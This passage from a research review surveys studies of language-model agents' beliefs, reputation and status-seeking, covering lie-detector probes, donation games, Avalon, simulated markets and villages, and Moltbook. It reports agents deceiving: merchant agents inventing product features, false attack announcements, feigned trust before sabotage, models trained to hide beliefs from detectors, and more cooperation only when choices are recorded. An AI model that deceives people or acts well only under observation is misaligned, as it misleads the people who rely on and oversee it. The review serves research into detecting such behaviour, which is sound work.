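The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that two early techniques for reading truth from activations failed to generalise in basic ways, and argued that they would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if models had beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, then proposed that a belief-like internal representation should be accurate, guide what the model does, cohere with the model's other representations, and work uniformly across subjects. Ni and Zou's retained premise arguably guides behaviour in the two Qwen models, but they tested it on only a few kinds of fact and did not test its coherence.

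Other researchers have used *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. Prompting changed what the model asserted but barely changed what the probes classified as true. When challenged, a version trained on examples of the characters' speech defended their outdated claims 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.9 per cent for claims that are still accepted. This suggests that a character's statements are a performance. But more intensive character training raised the rate for outdated claims to 62 per cent, so a role can become harder to separate from the model's own judgment.

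Probes also have trouble with role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) placed true and false answers after the same prompt, which described a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. One existing probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Many of the probes had partly learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. A new probe, trained on examples in which following instructions meant giving a false answer, scored 0.98 on the same test.

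In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describe a circularity in validating any of these tools. To test a lie detector, researchers need a model that definitely believes the opposite of what it says, but establishing that is already a form of lie detection. As a partial solution, they trained models that stated a hidden belief in their written reasoning and denied it in their answers. Detectors based on activations or word probabilities had median accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 when models lied because a prompt told them to, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the specially trained models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

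All of this work concerns facts. Whether to submit a manuscript now or run more experiments has no agreed answer, so even a perfect truth probe could not identify the junior academic's opinion.

### An experiment to separate the readings

A better experiment would use a question that has a correct answer, in a situation where the agent has a reason to conceal it. Suppose an agent reviews two programs and sees some test results for each. A senior colleague, who will decide on its promotion, argues for the worse program. After the discussion, the researchers save the record and ask a fresh copy of the agent each question, so that no answer can influence another.

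They would vary the test results, the character's stated opinion of the colleague, and the wording of the private question. In a separate call, they would also have the agent choose which program to install, knowing that further tests will score the choice. The three readings predict different results:

| Change | If the answer reports a judgment | If it performs a character | If it depends on wording |
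|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger test results | Follows the results | Follows the character's stated opinion | Changes little |
| Character admires the colleague instead of doubting them | Changes little | Sides with the colleague | Changes little |
| "Speak off the record" replaces a plain question | Changes little | Becomes more confessional, in line with the character | Changes even without a senior colleague |
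| Agent chooses a program to install | Matches the private answer | Matches while the character description remains | Matches only if the wording is similar |

The agent should make the installation choice both with and without its biography, because an agent that plays its role well might also make decisions in that role. Another version should present the colleague's arguments as unattributed text, to measure the effect of repetition. The plain question should also appear in two forms that differ only in whether others will see the answer, to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of inviting a confession.

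The private question could also ask how likely each program is to pass the further tests. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a check for such answers in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If a stated probability reflects everything the agent knows about the outcome, the agent's decisions should not help predict that outcome any further. Suppose an agent gives ten programs a 60 per cent chance each of passing and installs five of them. If, over many such sets, the installed programs pass much more often than the others, the agent was using information it left out of its private answer. Yamin and colleagues found such omissions in medical diagnosis tasks, though they were small for the strongest models.

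The check would not detect an agent that installed a program to please the colleague, because the colleague's preference does not affect whether the program works. To detect this motive, the researchers would have to remove the colleague's say over promotion and see whether the agent's public answer moved closer to its private one.

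## Repeated games in which reputation carries over

An agent's private answer doesn't show what it would do if its choice had consequences. In a repeated game, an agent can give up points now and may get something back later, depending on who has heard what it did. It can react to other players' records, for instance by refusing to help a known cheat. It can also manage its own record by helping someone now so that others will treat it well later. Only managing its own record comes close to status-seeking, but the two behaviours are easy to confuse because either can make a group more cooperative.

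### How an act becomes a reputation

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) defines *indirect reciprocity* as helping someone because this makes it more likely that someone else will help you later. The two players don't have to meet again, but others have to learn what happened. Researchers usually study it with the donation game. In this game, a donor can give up an amount *c* so that a recipient gets a larger benefit *b*, but the donor gains nothing by giving if nobody will remember them.

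Observers also need a rule for judging donors. Researchers call this rule a social norm, and *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) sets it out as a table that turns players' actions and current reputations into a new reputation. A simple version has four entries, because the donor either helps or refuses, and the recipient's reputation is either good or bad. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, use four well-known norms of this kind as reference points:

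| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient | Resulting cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | 75% |
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | 24% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which people copy strategies that earn more, everyone agrees about everyone's reputation, and help gives the recipient five times what the donor gives up. Image Scoring gives a donor who refuses a known cheat the same bad name as one who refuses an honest person, a flaw that *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) also points out. Under Shunning, anyone who deals with a bad recipient becomes bad too, so bad reputations spread. Stern Judging works best, but only if people agree about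 who is bad. When people formed their own opinions, a norm close to Stern Judging produced almost no cooperation, while one close to Image Scoring sustained moderate cooperation.

To find out which norms language models apply, Pires and colleagues gave 21 of them a set of 43,200 short stories in which a donor helped or refused to help a recipient. They also told each model its own earlier opinion of the recipient, then asked it to judge the donor as good or bad. When the recipient was good, all but one model broadly followed the pattern in the table.

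The models disagreed about how to judge people's behaviour towards recipients with bad reputations. Most approved of helping these recipients but differed over refusing to help, which put the models somewhere between Image Scoring and Simple Standing. Newer and larger versions tended to be closer to Simple Standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to Stern Judging, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards Shunning, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule. Judgements also varied with the setting of the story and, to a lesser extent, with the gender and apparent cultural background of the people in it.

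These are older models judging people rather than agents. But if agents' judges differ in the same way, an agent that wants a good reputation has to know who is judging it. Refusing to help a cheat would raise its standing with Llama 3.3 70B and lower it with Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose judgements are close to the Image Scoring norm. None of the game studies here tests whether agents adjust their behaviour to the norm their judges apply.

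### Individual records and group loyalty

Agents react to records even when the records conflict with group loyalty. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put agents into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In the test decisions that followed, agents could also keep points for themselves. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave its own group minus the points it gave the other group.

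When agents could not keep points for themselves, the group label alone produced a median of about 6 points of favouritism in the twelve OpenAI models it affected most. That median fell to about 2 once agents could keep the points. Ten rounds of shared history then added between 3.5 and 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

To test how this history affected the agents, Chen replaced it with scripted histories. Agents that saw each group favour itself favoured their own group, and agents that saw even splits showed almost no favouritism. When the script showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, all 15 models favoured the other group too.

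In another script, each group favoured its own members, but the candidate from the agent's group had been stingy towards the agent and the candidate from the other group had been generous. Eleven of the 15 models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest gave more to their own side. An individual's record could therefore reverse in-group favouritism in the more capable models. When Chen also displayed the group labels, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o went back to slightly favouring their own side. Because the records showed how each candidate had treated the agent itself, rewarding the generous one is closer to direct reciprocity than to trusting a stranger's reputation.

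GPT-6 Astra showed the clearest response to records of past choices. When its groups played live, it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. After a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, it showed 5.6 points of favouritism. That favouritism was 5.0 points when the history contained only other agents' choices and 0.2 when it contained only Astra's own. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but hardly any favouritism towards its own. Agents had no reason to try to look good in these decisions.

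One of Chen's results does resemble concern for reputation. After a group member was caught cheating, agents could pay one point to disavow the cheat publicly, and at least 96 per cent did so on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Among the stronger models, fewer agents paid if the rest of the group had already condemned the cheat. Those that paid may have wanted to protect their own reputation, or just wanted somebody to condemn the cheating. Offering a secret disavowal, also for one point, would help to separate these motives. Among the Claude models, all Haiku 4.5 agents paid, compared with 12 per cent of Sonnet 5.5 agents and no Opus 5.5 agents.

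### Fifty games of Avalon

Reputations can form even when they have little basis. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had five copies of GPT-5.1 play 50 consecutive games of Avalon, a party game of hidden roles. Two players are secretly evil and know each other. The other three are good, and one of them, Merlin, knows who is evil. For each mission, a leader proposes a team, which everyone discusses and votes on. The members of an approved team then secretly choose success or failure. Good players have to choose success, and a single choice of failure makes the mission fail. Three failed missions win the game for the evil side. Three successful missions win it for the good side unless the evil side then guesses who Merlin is, so Merlin has to hide what they know.

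Roles changed at random between games. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote notes about one another, which they could read in later games. They described players as "straightforward" almost only when those players had been good. They used the word for Bob 27 times when he had been good and never when he had been evil. Hindsight may explain this pattern, since the agents knew the roles when they wrote the notes. The agents also cited earlier games 105 times in their discussions.

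Ellawela counted the positive words each player had received by game 20, then looked at who joined approved teams in the remaining games. The two best-regarded players, Alice and Diana, together took 150 places on those teams, 46 per cent more than the 103 taken by the two worst-regarded, Bob and Eve. The difference is 38 per cent when the times leaders chose themselves are excluded.

Players with better reputations were therefore chosen more often, but reputation was a poor guide to whom to trust. All the players were copies of one model, and a player's past roles gave no information about which side it was on now. One agent warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". Because the notes praised players mostly for games in which they had good roles, Alice and Diana may simply have drawn such roles more often early on. The comparison also involves only four players in one series,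 so chance could have produced much of the gap.

Within a single game, evil players sometimes let early missions succeed to gain the others' trust, then sabotaged a later one. In a separate set of 18 games, they did this in none of the six games at low reasoning effort, five of the six at medium effort and four of the six at high effort. In other five-player games at low effort, they did it in 27 of 76. In one game at medium effort, Eve let the first and third missions succeed before sabotaging a later one.

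More reasoning seems to have made this strategy more common, though the samples are small. A player using it had to anticipate how its conduct would look to the others and give up an early chance of sabotage. The strategy is also a standard way to play an evil role, so the agents were pursuing the goal the game had given them. The trust they gained was useful only until the end of the game, when all roles were revealed, and nothing in the results suggests that agents behaved well in one game to win trust in the next.

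### A record of broken promises

If agents care about their own record, making it visible should improve their conduct. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game where 20 GPT-5-mini agents managed industry, armies and a shared natural environment, and could attack their neighbours. In some versions, agents could also announce whom they would attack next, and the researchers compared each announcement with what the agent did on the following turn.

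Agents' announcements were false 44 per cent of the time without permission to lie and 65 per cent of the time with it. Most of the increase came from *diversion*, or announcing one target and attacking another, which rose from 17 to 34 per cent of announcements. *Bluffing*, or threatening an attack and not carrying it out, rose less. *Backstabbing*, or promising peace and then attacking, never exceeded about 2 per cent.

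Some of these announcements may not have been lies. All the agents moved between an announcement and the next attack, so an agent might have changed its plan because its target had become stronger or a better one had appeared. The comparison can't distinguish such changes from deception. But the effect of giving permission suggests that at least some of the false announcements were deliberate.

In half of the versions with announcements, agents also saw a summary of how truthful each neighbour had been. The overall rate of false announcements stayed almost the same, although backstabbing became rarer. An agent that wanted a record of honesty should also have cut down on bluffs and diversions, since these counted against it too. Perhaps the agents cared only about the betrayals that others would resent most, but backstabbing was already so rare that its decline is weak evidence for this.

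The record still seems to have helped the group. It reduced the share of games in which the environment collapsed from 13 per cent to zero, and left more of the environment intact. The agents made about as many false announcements as before, so the record is more likely to have helped by letting them consider their neighbours' past behaviour when deciding how to act than by making them more honest.

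### Penalties when nobody can check the truth

Bhandary and colleagues could compare every announcement with the facts, but that is often impossible in an online marketplace, where only the seller knows whether a jacket is really waterproof. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language-model merchants wrote their own product listings. Under competitive pressure, the merchants invented between 63 and 80 per cent of the features they added, depending on the model, even though the prompt told them to be honest.

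The platform in this market sees only complaints, and some of those come from satisfied customers who complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that uses nothing else:

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

*P* is the reputation a seller loses in a round, *D* is its complaint rate, and *r* is its current reputation, from 0 to 1. The platform ignores complaints up to the allowance τ and sets the penalty's overall severity with *c*. The factor λ makes the penalty harsher for sellers with a good reputation, because buyers question their claims less and so complain less often about the same lie.

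The researchers set τ to about 0.075 and λ to about 3.6. An honest seller then loses nothing if 5 per cent of buyers complain by mistake. If 17.5 per cent complain, the excess over τ is 0.1, so a seller with the worst reputation loses 0.1*c* and one with the best loses 0.46*c*. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a flat penalty for every complaint. Sellers that lied lost reputation and therefore customers, so the rule protected buyers even from sellers that kept lying.

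Most merchants kept lying, and falling ratings and sales alone hardly changed how much they invented. They became more honest only when the researchers added a note after each fall in their score, telling them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have lowered them. When this note stayed in the merchant's memory, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. An unrelated note added at the same points had no effect.

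Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants acted out of self-interest, since they lied when there was no penalty and held back when lying reduced their sales. But merchants that could lie without penalty never received the note, because their scores never fell. When the researchers sent it every round, merchants became more honest whether or not lying was penalised, so the advice alone was enough to change their behaviour. The merchants protected their reputation only when the prompt told them to, which is a reason to give agents an explicit warning as well as a penalty.

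### Gossip and the value of the future

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) told agents to pursue their long-term interest and had them play the donation game. No two agents met twice, and each donor became a recipient in the next round. After every decision, the recipient could broadcast a message about the donor to the whole group, in one of five tones from praise to criticism. Later donors could read all earlier messages.

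Theory predicts when this gossip should matter. Helping costs *c* now and, if the donor's good name persuades the next partner to help, brings in *b* one round later. An agent that values a point in the next round at γ points now gains by helping if

γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b

In this study, *c* was 1 and *b* was 5, so a donor can gain by helping when γ is at least 0.2. The prediction also requires that nobody knows when the game will end. In a known last round, a good reputation has no value, and a self-interested donor refuses to help. So the donor in the second-to-last round has no reason to help either, and the same argument applies back to the first round.

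The table shows how often donors helped when the prompt described the game as endless:

| Model | No gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% | 90% | 27% |
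| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% |

Gossip made a large difference, but the first two columns don't show why, because gossip gave donors both an audience and records to react to. The last three columns are more informative because gossip was available in all of them and only the value of the future changed. DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini almost always helped when a good reputation was worth having, and almost never when γ fell below the threshold of 0.2. Reacting to praise for other donors can't explain this difference, so these two models were managing their reputations.

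GPT-4o mini, by contrast, helped in every round even when future payoffs counted for almost nothing, so its generosity looks like a habit or a response to a friendly group.

A known last round had a similar effect. The models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly refused to help in games of fixed length, even with gossip, while some of the chat models kept helping. DeepSeek and o4-mini therefore meet two conditions for strategic concern with reputation: they gave up reward to help others, and they stopped when a good reputation lost its value. However, they had been prompted to maximise their own long-term reward, and they valued a good reputation for the help it would bring. They may have had no interest in other agents' respect for its own sake.

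Earlier donation games also produced different results for different models. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* followed groups over many generations. According to Horibe and Toyokawa's summary in *Strategy Evolution in Repeated Donation Games among Large Language Model*, cooperation evolved among Claude agents but not among Gemini or GPT-4o agents. Zhu and colleagues object that agents in this earlier design had central access to records and played a fixed number of rounds. By the argument about last rounds, self-interested agents should not have cooperated at all under those rules, so Claude's cooperation may have been closer to GPT-4o mini's generosity than to o4-mini's calculation.

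Gossip was fairly resistant to abuse. Zhu and colleagues added two colluding agents that praised each other, spread false criticism of everyone else and never helped. With most models, the other agents still earned more than the colluders, because they checked the gossip against their own experience. The wording of the gossip was also useful, since cooperation fell sharply when the researchers replaced messages with a 1 or a 0, unless the agents shared a convention about what the digits meant.

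The agents also used the gossip differently. After a refusal, reasoning models criticised the donor in about three-quarters of their messages, while chat models made neutral comments in a similar share of theirs. Criticism does not reduce the critic's payoff, but it also brings no direct return from a donor whom the critic will never meet again. It benefits the whole group, which learns whom to avoid.

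### Choices on and off the record

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents manage their reputations. The agents played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cooperated earned 3 points each and two who defected earned 1 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player nothing. In half of the trials, the agent read in its prompt that its choice would go on a record visible to future opponents, and in the other half that its choice was anonymous. The agent usually also saw its opponent's public score.

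The study covers five open models with no more than 12 billion parameters. The three reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when their choices were recorded than when they were not, and the two ordinary instruction-tuned models 3.9 points more often. All five responded much more strongly to the opponent's score than to whether their own choices were recorded. The reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with high-scoring opponents than with low-scoring ones, and the instruction-tuned models 37 points more often.

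The smaller effect is still evidence of reputation management, at least for the reasoning models. It came from a promise alone, since no future opponent ever appeared. When their moves were not recorded, the reasoning models sometimes defected slightly more against opponents with the highest possible score than against those one point lower, as though taking advantage of partners they could trust.

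The effect of visibility can also depend on what others are doing. In the public-goods games of *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), GPT-4.1 was usually opportunistic, but it reversed its strategy when its choices were public and a fifth of the group consisted of agents planted to cooperate.

Jung and colleagues also found that reasoning models tend to think only one round ahead. In 30-round matches against the same opponent, Qwen3-8B let *p* be the chance that the opponent would cooperate and calculated that cooperating would earn 3*p* and defecting 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, which is always higher. The calculation is right for one round but leaves out how the opponent will respond in the next.

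Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total. Qwen cooperated more often with generous opponents than with exploitative ones, and the gap grew from 53 percentage points before the reminder to 80 after it. Their summary table sets the 80 beside 29, the average for all three reasoning models, which makes the reminder look more effective than it was. The reminder did not help Llama 3.1 8B.

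The result comes from repeated play with one partner, so it does not show that a reminder makes agents care what strangers think. Short-term calculation does not fully explain the models' behaviour either. The reasoning models cooperated 60 per cent of the time in single rounds without any information about the opponent's reputation, even though Qwen's formula always favours defecting in those rounds.

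### Cooperation without a reputation

Reputation prevents defection only if agents value the future and can learn what others have done. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with three alternatives across four games and six models: repeated play with the same partner, a mediator that chooses on behalf of players who delegate to it, and contracts that attach payments to particular actions. All six models always defected when they played a game once without any of these mechanisms. Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation among capable models. The benefit of repeated play shrank drastically when partners varied.

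A contract can change the incentives within a single round. In the study's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate earn 2 points each, two who defect earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while the other player gets nothing. If both players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the other player 2 points, defecting always earns 1 point and cooperating always earns 2. A selfish agent should then cooperate even with a stranger it will never meet again, and even when nobody is watching.

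## Simulated societies and a social network for agents

In the games with reputation records, researchers decided what went on an agent's record and how the agent could benefit from a good one. In a real society, people also decide among themselves what counts as impressive, and their standards change over time. Two groups of researchers have simulated societies in which language-model agents could do something similar. Since January 2026, agents have also been voting on one another's posts outside the laboratory, on a social network called Moltbook.

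### How a handbag becomes a status symbol

*A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 residents of Los Angeles, all played by Google's Gemma 3 27B. The agents had different biographies and amounts of money, from around $500 for the poor to more than $100,000 for the rich.

The simulation lasted five days. Each day began with five rounds of trading in a market for food, clothing, gadgets and accessories, ranging from street tacos to Rolex watches. Each agent then had three private experiences, such as events at work, and was told it was starving if it had run out of food. After that, it went on a first date with someone new. It read a description of one thing its date was wearing, talked for 80 turns, and stored its impressions in memory, where they could affect the next day's trading. One control group traded for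 the same 25 rounds without private experiences or dates. Another had the private experiences but no dates and behaved much like the first, so the dates explain why the agents in the full simulation behaved differently.

Suppose one agent wears a Rolex on a date and its partner compliments the watch. Both remember the exchange. The next day the partner is more likely to think that people like itself buy Rolexes, and if it gets one, it may wear the watch on a later date. The number of watches is limited, so the extra bids push up the price.

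The table shows how much of the trading went to status goods, meaning the most expensive clothing and accessories:

| | Share of purchases | Share of bids |
|---|---|---|
| Real brands, no dates | 21% | 12% |
| Real brands, dates | 35% | 31% |
| Real brands, dates, prices held at starting level | 48% | 45% |
| Invented brands, no dates | 18% | 19% |
| Invented brands, dates | 29% | 33% |

In the one run whose prices the researchers chart in detail, the Chanel handbag and a collectible Labubu doll became much more expensive after agents started dating. Without dating, the handbag's price drifted down and the doll's stayed flat. A Beanie Baby, included as a cheap substitute for the Labubu, rose from $9 to $200. A laptop's price also rose in that run, although no agent wore one on a date, so visibility doesn't explain every increase.

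A Veblen good is one that people want more of as its price rises. The Labubu fitted this description, since a 1 per cent higher price was associated with 1.45 per cent more demand. For mid-priced and expensive clothing and accessories as a group, a 1 per cent higher price was associated with 6.64 per cent less demand. Even for the Labubu, talk on dates may have raised demand and so raised the price, rather than the reverse.

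One test of this explanation held prices at their starting level. Demand for status goods rose even further, so the agents didn't need to see prices climb to want them. But a Chanel handbag still cost far more than a taco, so its price could have signalled wealth. Some of the extra demand may also have come from the goods staying affordable.

### Convention or a desire for status

Cross and colleagues argue that their agents learned a convention and did not have a built-in desire for status. In their theory, an agent predicts what would be appropriate from its situation and from what it has seen others do:

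P(status purchase | situation, memories of others) > P(status purchase | situation)

The same mechanism should work for signals that cost nothing. When Los Angeles agents chose a colour for their social media banners, those with a social life moved towards green and away from violet. Agents with biographies from Kerala, India, already preferred green, and social life strengthened the preference. Conventions could also change. On the sixth day of an extended simulation, the researchers introduced "influencers" who dismissed luxury goods as inauthentic and praised either hipster or streetwear items. Both kinds of influencer created demand for the items they praised, and a vintage film camera sold for more than $3,000 in one run. The Chanel handbag kept much of its value, as the theory would predict if agents still remembered the earlier fashion.

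These results fit the theory well, but the agents' design favours it. Before acting, each agent answered three questions, the last being what a person like it would do in such a situation. An agent that has to answer this question will probably follow convention, whatever the underlying model would otherwise do. The invented brands are also a weaker control than they seem. The "Serrurier Juliette Handbag" resembled a real luxury bag in price and description, so Gemma could have recognised the type of product without knowing the name.

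The dates also changed three things at once by showing agents what others owned, giving them an audience for their own purchases and providing an occasion to dress up. The researchers could separate imitation from a wish to impress by letting agents see their partners' clothes while telling them that their own would stay hidden. If agents still bought handbags, imitation would be enough to explain the purchases. A wish to impress should also grow if partners could choose whom to see again, but in this simulation every agent met someone new the next day however well the date went.

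### Authority in a simulated village

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how some agents come to direct the work of others. It starts from the sociologist Fei Xiaotong's account of rural China, in which obligations spread out from each person like ripples and are strongest among close kin. The simulated village had two clans of six agents and six agents without families, all running on DeepSeek-V3 in the main experiment.

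In each of 30 rounds, agents made short speeches and proposed how they and up to three others should divide their time among three resources. Each agent then decided what work to do, and each community pooled and shared what it had produced.

After each round, every agent rated the others' public acts from 1 to 5 on five scales. These covered how much respect the act showed, whether the actor was trying to command, negotiate or submit, how helpful or harmful the act was, how strong the actor seemed, and how intense the act was. If one agent told another to spend all its time on a single resource, the second might rate the order high for command and low for respect. Each agent then used its ratings to judge whether an actor's conduct deserved praise, condemnation or correction, and updated its trust in that actor on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust affected which agents formed a community in the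 next round.

The researchers did not measure authority from the ratings of respect. They compared each proposal *p* for another agent's work with that agent's actual allocation *a*:

d² = Σ (p − a)²

The sum covers the three resources. If one agent suggests a split of 60, 20 and 20 per cent and the other chooses 50, 30 and 20, d² is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.02. An agent's authority is higher when these distances are small for its proposals, and zero if it makes no proposals to others.

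Authority stayed unequal throughout the simulation. The agents that made the most proposals to others had the most authority. Adding the number of proposals to the statistical model raised the share of variation in authority it explained from about 10 to 70 per cent, while the complexity of agents' speeches and their accumulated gains had little independent effect. When all agents had the same skills, those that adjusted their work to suit the community gained no extra authority.

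Part of this pattern follows from the definition, since an agent that proposes nothing to others scores zero. The measure also can't distinguish giving an order from correctly guessing what a neighbour will do. Agents soon settled into specialised work, so an agent could score highly by proposing that its neighbour carry on as before. Measuring influence would require knowing what the neighbour would have done without the proposal.

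### How much the prompts build in

Ji and colleagues did not tell the agents about Fei's theory, but they built many of its elements into the simulation. The prompts reminded agents of their family membership when they rated acts, judged conduct and chose their work. The researchers also preset starting levels of trust and a "kinship protection floor", which apparently kept trust between relatives from falling too low. Other instructions specified what kinds of behaviour should raise or lower trust. It is therefore not very surprising that, when everyone had the same skills, agents sent only 6.9 per cent of their proposals to the rival family, compared with 34.2 per cent within their own.

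The prompts also told agents to look for respect and command, so the experiment can't show that they would notice these on their own. The published analysis of how ratings affected trust uses the scale for benefit and harm, and it doesn't show that respected agents gained authority.

To test whether authority came from the agents' social reasoning, the researchers removed the ratings, moral judgments and trust levels. DeepSeek's average authority fell by 70 per cent, from 0.186 to 0.056. But its share of proposals addressed to other agents fell almost as steeply, from 44 to 14 per cent, and making fewer such proposals can automatically lower the authority score. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supports the researchers' explanation better, because its authority fell by 39 per cent while its share of proposals to others hardly changed. The results for GPT-4o-mini add little, because its figures in the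 comparison tables are identical to DeepSeek's on several measures, which looks like a mistake.

The agents' gains in the simulation depended on what the community produced, so they had a practical reason to influence one another's work even if they didn't care what others thought of them. Nothing in the simulation required them to want authority.

### What a convincing simulation requires

In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) set out six requirements for simulations meant to support claims about human societies: profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. Of the 34 published studies they could assess, only three met all six.

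To test unawareness, five models were shown the instructions from these studies and asked what each simulation was for. They answered correctly 47.6 per cent of the time. They also judged that 65.3 per cent of the instructions steered agents too much, but this figure may be too high because the models, unlike human experts, often counted an assigned personality as steering.

A model that can identify an experiment when asked may not think about its purpose while taking part. Zhou and colleagues therefore also repeated five published experiments under stricter designs:

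| Published experiment | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56% to 33% of agents |
| Balanced friendships, such as two friends with a shared enemy | Agents had to infer relationships from conversation | Balanced groups fell from 61% to 34% |
| Passing a message along a chain | Removed an instruction to be accurate | Messages lost their meaning faster |
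| Following the herd | A discussion replaced a count of others' answers | Agents changed their answers much less |
| Growth of a social network | Conversations replaced a list of everyone's number of friends | The network matched the pattern in human data better |

The friendship experiment is the most convincing evidence that recognition matters. In the original version, agents named social balance theory in their reasoning, and hiding the purpose of the experiment substantially reduced the effect. The herd experiment is harder to interpret because a majority is harder to work out from a discussion than from a count. Agents may have followed the herd less because they were less sure what the majority thought. In the network experiment, the stricter design made the published effect more realistic, so better methods don't always make a social pattern disappear.

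Neither the status-goods simulation nor the village was part of this audit. Applying the six requirements to them gives the following:

| Requirement | Status goods | Village authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Profile:** agents differ as people do | Individual biographies | Different families, preferences and moral leanings |
| **Interaction:** agents respond to one another | Yes, on dates | Yes, through speeches and proposals |
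| **Memory:** experience carries over | Yes | Yes |
| **Minimal control:** prompts do not suggest the result | Doubtful, because agents consider what people like them would do | Weak, because prompts emphasise family, respect and command |
| **Unawareness:** agents cannot tell what the study is about | Not tested | Not tested, though the prompts did not mention Fei's theory |
| **Realism:** researchers compare results with human data | Mostly compared with economic theory and known trends | Compared with theory and ethnography, but not calibrated to data |

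Both simulations are much richer than a single question about what ten other people chose. Their main weakness is limited experimental control, which is a bigger problem in the village. The status-goods prompts did not instruct agents to admire expensive things, and the comparison with agents that had no dates is informative because both groups used the same basic reasoning. In the village, the prompts contained most of the important social distinctions from the start. For both simulations, researchers could check whether agents were unaware of the study's purpose by asking a fresh copy of the model to guess it from an agent's prompts.

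### Votes and karma on Moltbook

Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit, but only agents are supposed to post. According to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), an agent's public score, called karma, rises by one with each upvote and falls by one with each downvote. The site also has a karma leaderboard (*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, 2026). A status-seeking agent could therefore try to raise its score or its place on the leaderboard.

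Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents learned from votes. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups, for example of ten, and compared the meaning of each group with that of the next. Their measure of adaptation was

NP = Δ(bottom) − Δ(top)

Δ(top) is the change in distance from the agent's most popular posts, and Δ(bottom) is the change in distance from its least popular. NP is positive if the agent moves towards what others liked and away from what they didn't. The results centred on zero and were almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Some agents may still have sought votes, but they were too few, or their changes too small, to shift the overall pattern.

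Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, came to the opposite conclusion. They compared each agent's behaviour before and after its most upvoted post. The agents with the most karma published about 60 per cent of their posts after that point, compared with about 35 per cent for agents with a karma of around 5. If the most upvoted post came at a random point in an agent's history, the share would be about half. Popular agents may have posted more because of the votes, or collected more karma because they kept posting.

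Feng and colleagues also found that 71 per cent of agents moved further from their stated personas after their most popular post. They had no comparison group, so this could be an effect of time alone, since agents in their data drifted from their personas during the first week regardless of votes. Automated token-trading messages, which made up 96 per cent of all posts on 9 February, could also have added to the drift. The shuffled comparison by Li and colleagues is therefore better evidence about what agents posted, though it doesn't test whether votes made them post more often.

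Most agents probably had little feedback to learn from. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments and found that 97.3 per cent of comments received no upvotes and 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to their own discussions. Agents visited the site by running through a checklist, by default every 30 minutes, and ignored the advice to upvote good posts until it was added to the checklist. Researchers could measure the effect of approval directly by adding upvotes to randomly chosen posts and tracking what their authors did next.

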